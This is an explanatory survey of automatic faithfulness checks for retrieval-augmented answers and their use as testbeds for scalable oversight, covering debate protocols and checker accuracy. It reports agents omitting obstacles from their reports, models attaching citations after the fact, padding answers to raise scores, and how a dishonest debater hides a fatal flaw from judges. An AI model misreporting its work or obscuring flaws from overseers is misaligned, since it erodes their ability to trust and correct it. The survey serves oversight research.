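# Reference-free faithfulness checks as a testbed for scalable oversight

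## What these checks measure and why they could test oversight methods

Reference-free faithfulness checks automatically test whether an AI system's answer follows from the documents it looked up. They are "reference-free" because they don't need a correct answer written in advance. Companies run these checks on systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, such as a bank's internal rules or a set of environmental permits. AI safety researchers study a similar problem called scalable oversight, which is how a person or a weak model can supervise an AI system that is better at the task than they are. The companies' systems could be a testing ground for oversight methods because an experimenter can check the answer against the documents afterwards and find out whether the overseer was right.

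### Scoring answers without an answer key

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from retrieved text instead of from what it learned in training. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the model's prompt along with the question. *RAGAS* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using retrieval. A model on its own cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models are poor at retaining facts that rarely appear in their training text.

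The design adds new ways to fail. The search may return the wrong passages, or the model may ignore or garble the right ones. Counting these failures directly requires gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on whether each answer is right. Es and colleagues assume that a team building a RAG system normally has none. *Deepchecks* (2026), which describes a vendor's evaluation tool, notes that having people annotate reference answers is expensive. Even a full set of reference answers would be awkward to use. Exact matching works when the answer is a date or a name, but *RAG-TESTER* (2026) notes that two open-ended answers can mean the same thing and share little wording.

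What the operator always has is the question, the passages and the answer, and the RAGAS metrics use only those. The central one is faithfulness (other papers say groundedness): the degree to which the source supports the claims in the answer. Scoring takes two steps. A language model first rewrites the answer as a set of short statements, S. The model then goes through the statements and decides whether each one can be inferred from the passages, giving a brief explanation before each yes or no. If V is the set of statements that received a yes, the faithfulness score is

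F = |V| / |S|

Suppose someone asks a RAG system about the Eiffel Tower and its answer makes five claims: the tower stands in Paris, Gustave Eiffel's company built it, it opened in 1889, it served as the entrance to that year's World's Fair, and it is 330 metres tall. The retrieved passage supports the first four but doesn't mention the height, so the faithfulness score is F = 4/5 = 0.8. A claim fails if the passage doesn't support it, even if nothing there contradicts it. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, also fails both unsupported and contradicted claims.

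RAGAS pairs this score with two others. For answer relevance, a model reads the answer and writes several questions it could be answering, and the score is the average similarity between those questions and the user's question. Context relevance is the share of sentences in the retrieved text that help to answer the question. Neither score measures truth. Evasive answers lower answer relevance and padding in the retrieved text lowers context relevance, whether or not the content is accurate.

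The method is still in use, sometimes with small models as checkers. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports a RAG system for questions about AI policy. The system's developers tested it on 208 generated questions, with RAGAS faithfulness as the one key metric for the answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, both extracted the claims and checked them.

A checker is the program or model that performs a check of this kind, and four kinds of check are common. Claim splitting breaks a long answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that a checker can test one at a time. An entailment check tests whether a passage, taken as true, supports a claim. RAGAS faithfulness applies claim splitting and then an entailment check. Citation verification tests whether the passage cited for a sentence exists and supports that sentence. Consistency sampling,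 which unlike the others needs no source, puts the same question to a model several times and measures how far the answers agree in meaning, on the theory that a model's true answers vary less than its invented ones.

### Faithfulness, correctness and source reliance

The claim that lowered the Eiffel Tower answer's score by a fifth is correct (true of the world) but not faithful, because the passage didn't mention that the tower is 330 metres tall. A claim can also be faithful but incorrect. If the search returned a guidebook from before 2022, when a new antenna added six metres, and the model answered "324 metres", the passage would fully support the claim and F would be 1, even though the claim is false.

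Operators run into this second case in practice. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a RAG system that screens for breaches of environmental law, and warns that a report citing a wrongly retrieved condition can still count as faithful, because the metric compares the report with whatever the search returned. The developers therefore added a separate check of plant scope. In banking, according to *AuditKIT*, a grounded answer may rest on a document that is out of date or that the user had no right to see, so the toolkit separately tests whether each document was current on the date of the decision. The AI-policy paper claims too much when it says its faithfulness score measures the generator's ability to "be truthful". A high score means that the answer stayed within the passages, so how true the answer is depends on them.

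Real systems also produce answers that are good without being faithful. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report from a competition on scientific question answering, found that unconstrained frontier models generally scored higher on ROUGE and BERTScore, two measures of textual similarity. Its diagnostics traced the advantage to what the models remembered from training, not to the retrieved papers. This may not matter to a reader who only wants the answer, but it leaves one who needs to cite a supporting paper without a source.

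Another property is source reliance, which is whether the model actually used the source it cites. This depends on how the model produced the answer, so it can be missing even when everything on the page looks right. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and afterwards attached a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so an entailment check will correctly pass both, since the document does support the claim.

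Telling the cases apart requires changing the input or looking inside the model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, changed the input. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger that supported the answer. They then copied four words of the model's answer onto the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television passage, even though the Ledger passage was still in the prompt. One example doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but it shows that a few matching words can be enough to pull a citation away from the passage that contains the answer.

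"Faithfulness" has more than one meaning in this literature. Wallat and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" to mean that the cited document both supports the statement and causally influenced it, and "citation correctness" to mean support alone. The RAGAS "faithfulness" metric measures only support. Two papers can therefore report very different "faithfulness" figures for the same model without contradicting each other.

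### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight has two standard definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training AI models. This definition stresses the shortage of people's time. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used the term for supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, which stresses the shortage of human competence. Some researchers at Google DeepMind now call this second problem "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can suggest merely a large number of inputs. "Scalable oversight" now mostly refers to methods by which a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the demanding requirement that the method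 stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing.

Much of the worry concerns training, in which developers shape models with feedback from people or other models on which outputs are good. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once the people giving feedback can no longer tell which outputs are good, training may reward outputs that only look good, including misleading information and flattery. This can happen even when outputs are short and ordinary. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the example of a model that returns a single yes or no for each law it examines. The answer is easy to read but gives no clue about whether it is right.

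Mathematics supplied a large example on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of full solutions at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Within days, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repair, which they regard as normal for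 mathematics at this level.

Very few people can check any one of these papers, and nobody can check them all. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. That leaves close to 400 papers for human readers. Even for papers with Lean code, Louadi's *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that an expert must still judge whether the formal statement means what the original question meant. DeMillo and Lipton's opinion paper, *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), calls the release industrial pollution and argues that it will overwhelm the finite supply of human attention. Few papers have been withdrawn, so "noise" is a poor description, but the point about attention holds because three hours of computing can produce a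 proof that takes a specialist far longer to read.

Researchers have proposed several ways to help the weaker side. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy is closer to ordinary use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Users of RAG systems make that decision every day. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

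### Hiding the truth from the overseer

The 722 manuscripts are hard to use for testing an oversight method because nobody has verified answers to compare against. If a judge accepts a proof that no one else can follow, the experimenter can't tell whether the judge was right.

In RAG, the experimenter can know the correct answers, at least about whether a passage supports a claim, because both are usually short enough for a careful reader to check. When Es and colleagues had two people compare pairs of answers for faithfulness to a Wikipedia page, the two agreed in around 95% of cases. These were easy comparisons, since one answer in each pair came from a model that had the page's introduction and the other from a model that had no text at all. Agreement on a dense contract would presumably be lower. The experimenter can collect labels first and withhold them from the judge, along with the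 passage if the experiment calls for it. The judge then decides which claims to accept, using whatever help the oversight method provides, and the experimenter grades those decisions against the labels.

Neither the judge nor the model has access to the ground-truth labels, which are used here only to audit the judge. Hiding them from the model matters as much as hiding them from the judge, because a model that had them could shape its answers around them, and the audit would then measure something other than the judge's performance.

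Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built something close to this. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini models had given to users, and had high-quality human raters label each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Then 475 people recruited online rated the sentences, doing their own research on the web. An AI rater also judged each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching for evidence, picking out quotations and giving a verdict. The team ran the AI rater 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. They scored both the people and the AI rater against the hidden labels, and found that the AI rater was right more often than the typical human rater. They could not have established this by asking the people or the AI rater.

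The example also shows two limits of the idea. First, its labels measure correctness, so studying faithfulness would require different labels. Second, the separation was incomplete. The team sent sentences to humans when the AI rater's confidence was at or below a threshold, and chose that threshold from among those that scored best on the same labels used to grade the result. A strict hidden anchor would prevent this.

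How much we can learn about unverifiable work from such a test depends on why the overseer can't check the output. An overseer with an information gap has the skill to judge the output but lacks the source that the model has. A manager reading a summary of a contract that only the legal department can open is in this situation, and an experimenter can create it by hiding the passage. An overseer with an ability gap has all the material but lacks the skill to judge it, like most people reading one of OpenAI's proofs. An experimenter can imitate this by choosing a weaker judge, such as a small model or a layperson reading case law. The two gaps need different remedies, because an accurate quotation from the contract may be all the manager needs, but quoting the proof doesn't help a reader who can't follow it. Hiding a passage is the much easier experiment to run, and researchers have staged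 debates over hidden texts this way, but success there only shows that a method can close an information gap.

### Counting the overseer's mistakes

Accuracy can make a poor overseer look good. In a hypothetical audit of 200 claims, the source supports 160, and the checker accepts 155 of those along with 10 of the 40 unsupported claims. It is right on 185 of the 200 claims, so its accuracy is 92.5%. But its false-positive rate, the share of wrong or unsupported outputs that a check accepts, is 10/40, or 25%. The false-positive rate usually matters more for oversight, because the job is to stop bad outputs. If the model made fewer unsupported claims, the checker's accuracy would rise even though it was no better at catching them.

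Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, so their false-positive rate depends on where the operator sets the cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that the checker scores a random good item above a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported claims score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible supported-unsupported pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

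AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the claims, so it cannot show whether a particular cut-off is safe. Adding 0.1 to all four scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75. But an operator who accepts every claim scoring 0.75 or higher would reject both unsupported claims before the change and accept one of them after it, raising the false-positive rate from zero to a half.

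## Splitting an answer into claims and counting the supported ones

Most faithfulness checks split the answer into atomic claims, reword each one so that it makes sense on its own, label it as supported or unsupported, and calculate the share of claims that are supported. The approach comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), although summarization researchers had been counting similar units since 2004.

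### From sentences to a percentage

Min and colleagues wanted a unit smaller than the sentence because sentences are often partly right. In their data, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Failing every mixed sentence gives a sentence with one error the same score as one that is entirely made up, while adding a "partly supported" label makes disagreement between raters more likely. Raters can mark an atomic claim as simply supported or unsupported.

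FActScore tested three systems by prompting them for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators used Wikipedia to label each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported, as in RAGAS faithfulness, with Wikipedia as the source. A system's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

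The rewording step matters because a sentence often depends on the one before it. For example, an answer might say "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won again in 1911." Nobody can check the second sentence alone, so the splitter has to fill in who won what. If it writes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", it has turned a true sentence into a false claim, since the 1911 prize was for chemistry. The splitter's mistake then lowers the model's score. Rewording can't make every fact stand alone. Annotators marked some facts irrelevant because they built on an earlier statement that turned out to be unsupported.

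The score also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, keeps these assumptions. They sometimes fail even for biographies checked against Wikipedia, which are about as favourable a case as one could pick. When Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked unsupported, five were matters of opinion, one came from a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself, and three were annotators' errors.

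Human labelling cost $4 per biography, so the paper also presents an automatic version, whose results show how an average can hide a checker's mistakes. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts than a smaller checker built on Meta's LLaMA model. But most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts, so it overestimated the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT by 5.1 and 6.8 points. The LLaMA-based checker's errors went both ways and largely cancelled out, so its estimates were within 1.4 and 0.4 points. Someone ranking models might reasonably prefer the LLaMA-based checker for this reason. The reason doesn't apply to an overseer who has to accept or reject a single answer, because errors on other answers don't cancel an error on that one.

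### Omissions and refusals

The score measures precision, the share of the model's statements that the source supports. It doesn't measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that the model stated, so it doesn't depend on what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but would puzzle a reader, because it tells how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen.

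The score also excludes refusals, because it averages only over the prompts that the system answered. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each refusal scored zero, ChatGPT would fall from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT from 42.5% to 42.3%, which would cut ChatGPT's lead from 15.8 points to 7.7. Zero is probably too harsh, since refusing is better than making up a biography. But readers can't tell from the score alone how much the system gained by refusing.

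Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score. Systems with similar scores can produce very different numbers of facts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37. A count is only a rough guide to coverage, because a biography with 61 facts may still omit the one the reader needed.

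### A test with a complete list of facts

Measuring recall properly requires a list of everything the answer should have mentioned, and for most open questions nobody can write one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using timing data from Formula 1 racing. Fixed rules extract every checkable fact about a team's decision from the data. For an undercut, in which a driver stops for fresh tyres before a rival to gain time, the list contains the lap on which each driver stopped, the move and its outcome, and the time gained.

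The dataset covers 7,253 decisions from 157 races. A model receives the race data and a request, in English, Spanish or Portuguese, to explain a decision. A language model then extracts the claims from the explanation, and a program compares them with the data. Santillana summarises precision P and recall R by their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. (The usual name for this is the F1 score, which has nothing to do with the sport.) Six commercial and open models took part, on a sample of 207 decisions. These are the results in Portuguese:

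| Model | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

The most precise model, grok-4.3, stated less than half of the relevant facts and came last on the harmonic mean, while claude-sonnet-4-6 came first by a wide margin despite being the least precise. An operator choosing by faithfulness score alone would have picked grok-4.3, the model with the least complete explanations.

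The result about grok-4.3 is less robust than the paper's abstract suggests. It leads gpt-5.5 in precision by 0.001, and it comes last only in Portuguese, by 0.009. In English it had the best harmonic mean, 0.858, although a content filter had blocked about a third of its English prompts, so the models weren't all answering the same questions. The difference in spread between precision and recall is a more robust finding. In Portuguese, precision runs from 0.815 to 0.887, while recall runs from 0.462 to 0.844. Models that look about equally faithful can therefore differ almost twofold in how much information their answers give the reader.

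Santillana repeated the test with US government weather records, using five of the models and 150 records per language. The most precise model was again not the most complete. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision (0.864) and by far the highest recall (0.850), while grok-4.3 had the highest precision (0.945) and a recall of 0.508. Santillana says the effect was milder than in racing because a weather record contains only a handful of facts to omit.

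Santillana tried the obvious remedy of asking for complete answers, telling five models in English to state every fact that the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that prompting doesn't close the gap, but grok-4.3's results are strange. Its recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27 when it was told to leave nothing out, while its precision stayed at 0.88. Failed claim extractions could produce that pattern, since an explanation from which the program extracts no claims covers no facts. Santillana reports that such failures occurred in other runs and once reversed a ranking until rescoring corrected it. They may not be the cause here, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone rules out prompting.

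The results also call for caution because the paper has a single author and no human judged the explanations. Santillana compared the automatic scores with those of a separate AI judge on 120 explanations and found a moderate correlation of 0.55. That judge was gpt-5.5, one of the models under test. It is more reassuring that repeating the claim extraction with a model from another company gave the same ranking of systems.

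The extractor can also miss claims before checking starts, because it collects only certain types, such as pit laps and finishing positions. One model, explaining how a driver had held off a faster rival for two laps, wrote that the teammate who benefited was Verstappen and that the move had caused a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data the model had received. The extractor had no category for such claims and skipped them, so the explanation got a perfect score.

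Omission is already a problem in overseeing AI agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Prompting did help here, since extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A report that leaves out the missing file can consist entirely of true statements, so it would pass a claim-by-claim check. Unlike the reader of a biography, the overseer has the agent's log, which records the steps that failed. That log could serve as the list of facts to look for in the report, much as the timing data did for the races. No such list exists for a research summary or a proposed plan, where the overseer doesn't know what the model knew and left out.

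### Empty contexts and trivial claims

A faithfulness score can also be high when there was no source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) used 250 biomedical questions to compare five ways of searching for passages. As a baseline, they also had the model answer without passages. The answers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness with retrieval and 0.978 without it, the highest figure in the study.

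The explanation lies in how the evaluation software, DeepEval, counts. Bal and Puhan explain that it measures the absence of claims that contradict the context. Where RAGAS follows a support rule, DeepEval follows a contradiction rule:

F = 1 − (contradicted claims / all claims)

The two rules differ on claims that the context doesn't mention. The Eiffel Tower answer, whose height claim was missing from the passage, scores 4/5 under the support rule and 5/5 under the contradiction rule. Without the passage, it scores 0/5 under the support rule and still 5/5 under the contradiction rule, because an empty text neither supports nor contradicts anything. Bal and Puhan themselves call the 0.978 a measurement artefact.

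Their answer relevancy metric exposed the problem: it was 0.287 without passages and between 0.658 and 0.701 with them. They describe the answers without passages as plausible but generic biomedical text that missed the question. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the answers, so the exact figures may be off, but the artefact follows from the definition and would appear with any judge. It also affects ordinary use, because when a search returns passages on the wrong subject, they won't mention most of the answer's claims, and the contradiction rule will pass those claims.

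Under the support rule, a model can still raise its score by adding trivially true claims. If the source supports V of an answer's S claims, adding k more that it supports changes the score from V/S to (V + k)/(S + k). If the Eiffel Tower answer also said that the tower is a structure, that Paris is a city and three other things the passage supports, its score would rise from 4/5 to 9/10, even though it would still include the unsupported height.

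Counting supported claims works because every claim has equal weight, but this also means that a medical answer with 19 supported claims and one wrong dose scores 0.95. Annotators in the FActScore study could partly offset this by marking a fact irrelevant, which lowered the score as much as marking it unsupported. The automatic version labels facts only as supported or not.

The splitter can inflate the score even if the model doesn't pad its answer. One splitter might extract two claims from "the tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to the World's Fair", while another might add "the tower had an opening" and "there was a World's Fair". If the rest of the answer contains an error, the second splitter's extra claims give the same answer a higher score. Faithfulness scores from different tools are therefore hard to compare, even when both tools label every claim correctly.

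### Arguments that one false step can break

The claims in a biography are mostly independent. If the birthplace is wrong, the list of films may still be right, so a score of 90% is useful to the reader. In a proof, each step depends on others, so one false step can make the conclusion worthless even if the other 99 steps are correct and the proof scores 99%.

Many scalable oversight proposals still rely on splitting, because a person who can't judge a whole argument may be able to judge a small piece of it. In recursive debate, one AI system breaks its argument into subclaims, its opponent picks one to challenge, and the two repeat this until they reach something the judge can settle directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One system writes the code and another attacks it,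 and after a few rounds they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the code. The judge needs to check only one such claim per debate, provided that the honest side can steer the debate towards the error.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises when a long argument contains only a few flawed steps and neither debater knows which steps they are. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

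Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A quick mathematical test shows that the number has prime factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick some number X and argue that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false. But the honest debater can't be expected to know which one, because anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and factoring a number of this size is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano don't regard this case as a real threat, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They could find nothing similar in the physics arguments that would alert a judge.

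They also sketch how to construct these arguments. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then asserts the subclaim and uses it to support the answer. Each step looks like something an honest person would say. After many steps, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

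A claim-by-claim checker solves this only if it is extremely accurate. A checker that catches every false step but wrongly rejects 5% of true ones would reject about five steps in a sound 100-step argument, and about six if one of the steps were false. Those counts are too close to tell the two arguments apart. Human judges face the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano note that in the physics debates, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which they consider unreasonable to expect.

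If the debate can't find the error, the judge often can't read the whole argument instead. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short route to an answer whose human-readable version is far too long even for the system to write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind, partly because experts often know things from long experience that they couldn't break down into steps a layperson can check.

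### Making the prover show where the doubt is wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to address this problem, so that the honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. The estimator only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, bets that the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. In the last round, human judgment decides whether the subclaim is true. The prover earns a reward only if it bet in the right direction, and the reward is proportional to the estimator's error.

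Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing, even though nobody ever finds the false subclaim. Failing to find the flaw therefore hurts the prover, whereas in the older form of debate it made the honest critic lose.

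An estimator could abuse this by doubting everything, so an honest prover needs protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under two assumptions, provability and stability. Provability means that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in its own breakdown of the problem. Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which introduced an error into the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

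Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of q steps that must all hold is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has a 1/q chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is q.

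With d rounds per debate, developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, compared with q^d if the critic challenges subclaims at random. For ten subclaims per round and three rounds, a chain of necessary steps needs about 1,000 debates either way, while an argument with ρ = 4 needs about 64.

Stability serves only to protect correct arguments from unfair rejection. Even without it, an honest estimator can on average beat a prover who argues for false answers. But the protocol also rejects correct arguments if the prover can find no stable way to break them down. Mathematical proofs are likely to be among these. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and reserve debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

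The guarantee against a dishonest prover is weaker in practice than it sounds. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual question wrong. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor exceeds a billion for ten subclaims, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. Their proof constructs a suitable estimator, but each step needs access to the true answers, and they acknowledge that nobody could run the construction. They show that a good enough estimator exists, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce one.

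## Entailment checks against a source

Once an answer has been split into separate claims, an entailment check scores each claim against a passage from the source to decide whether the source supports it. General inference models, purpose-built checkers and prompted language models can all do this, at prices that differ several hundredfold. How well each one works depends heavily on the text, so an overseer needs labelled examples from a new task to tell whether a checker is reliable on it.

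### Turning a passage and a claim into a score

A general inference model learns from pairs of short texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Suppose a passage says only that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It entails the claim that the tower opened in the nineteenth century, contradicts the claim that it opened in 1901, and is neutral on the claim that it is 330 metres tall. The model computes a number for each label (e, c and n) and converts these into probabilities:

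P(entailment) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c) + exp(n))

If e = 2, c = 0 and n = 1, the claim scores 0.67, and an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would accept it. Contradicted and unmentioned claims both score low.

Sentences in AI answers are often harder to check than these training pairs, because they combine several facts whose support is scattered across the source. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give an example from a broadcast about airlines. One speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are outside their control. Another accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A model's summary said that airlines make both excuses "but experts disagree", which is wrong about the weather. To catch the error, a checker has to combine the two speakers' remarks and test four facts within one sentence.

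Tang and colleagues built training data for this by having GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim needed two sentences to support it, and then write new versions with one of those sentences missing. The incomplete versions no longer support the claim but share most of their content with the originals, so matching words is a poor way to tell them apart. They also deleted sentences one at a time from real documents. They trained their best checker, which has 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing inference dataset.

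MiniCheck takes a document D and a claim c and returns a score M(D, c) between 0 and 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. If there are several documents, the claim gets its highest score:

score(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c)

A claim fails if half of its support is in one document and half in another. Retrieving more documents can only raise the score, so each extra document is another chance to accept an unsupported claim.

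The third option is to prompt a large language model with the passage and the claim. RAGAS uses a yes-or-no answer, which needs no threshold. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to give a score from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the evidence directly supported every factual element of the claim.

Tang and colleagues compared the options on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets with about 13,000 test claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% and cost $107, while MiniCheck scored 74.7% and cost $0.24. A general inference model built on the same base model as MiniCheck also cost $0.24 but scored 61.4%, so most of MiniCheck's advantage came from its training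 data.

On these datasets, splitting each claim into smaller facts before checking it raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points while doubling its cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. Splitting still shows a reader which part of a sentence failed.

In 2026, several companies released another kind of checker, decision models, which take a text and a question and return only a probability. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November. They are also cheap. When models checked comments on research papers in *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a decision model called Jev cost about 2% as much as GPT-5.5.

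### One checker on five datasets

Ding and colleagues tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on others. They compared eight scorers: five measures of textual similarity, two general inference models and MiniCheck. Each test item paired a sentence from a generated answer with its evidence and a human verdict on whether the evidence supported it. Four datasets supplied 1,610 items and a fifth, HAGRID, supplied 2,150. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scorers and for the prompted Claude model, which Ding and colleagues ran on a smaller sample:

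| Dataset | General inference model | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Prompted Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.692 | 0.918 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.909 | 0.878 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engine answers) | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA (questions from experts) | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.731 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.793 | not tested |

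The general inference model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. BERTScore showed the reverse pattern, although it measures only textual similarity. MiniCheck avoided most of the general model's failure on LFQA and scored only 0.02 lower on AttributedQA.

Long answers are unlikely to be the cause of the collapse, since HAGRID also has long answers and the general inference model did better there than any other scorer. Long evidence is a more plausible explanation, since the evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and HAGRID's answers cite short quotations. But letting the model read twice as much text didn't help, and the gap remained when the evidence was of similar length. On items with 89 to 180 words of evidence, the model scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Ding and colleagues leave the cause open. The second inference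 model scored 0.720 on LFQA, so the collapse isn't a property of inference models in general.

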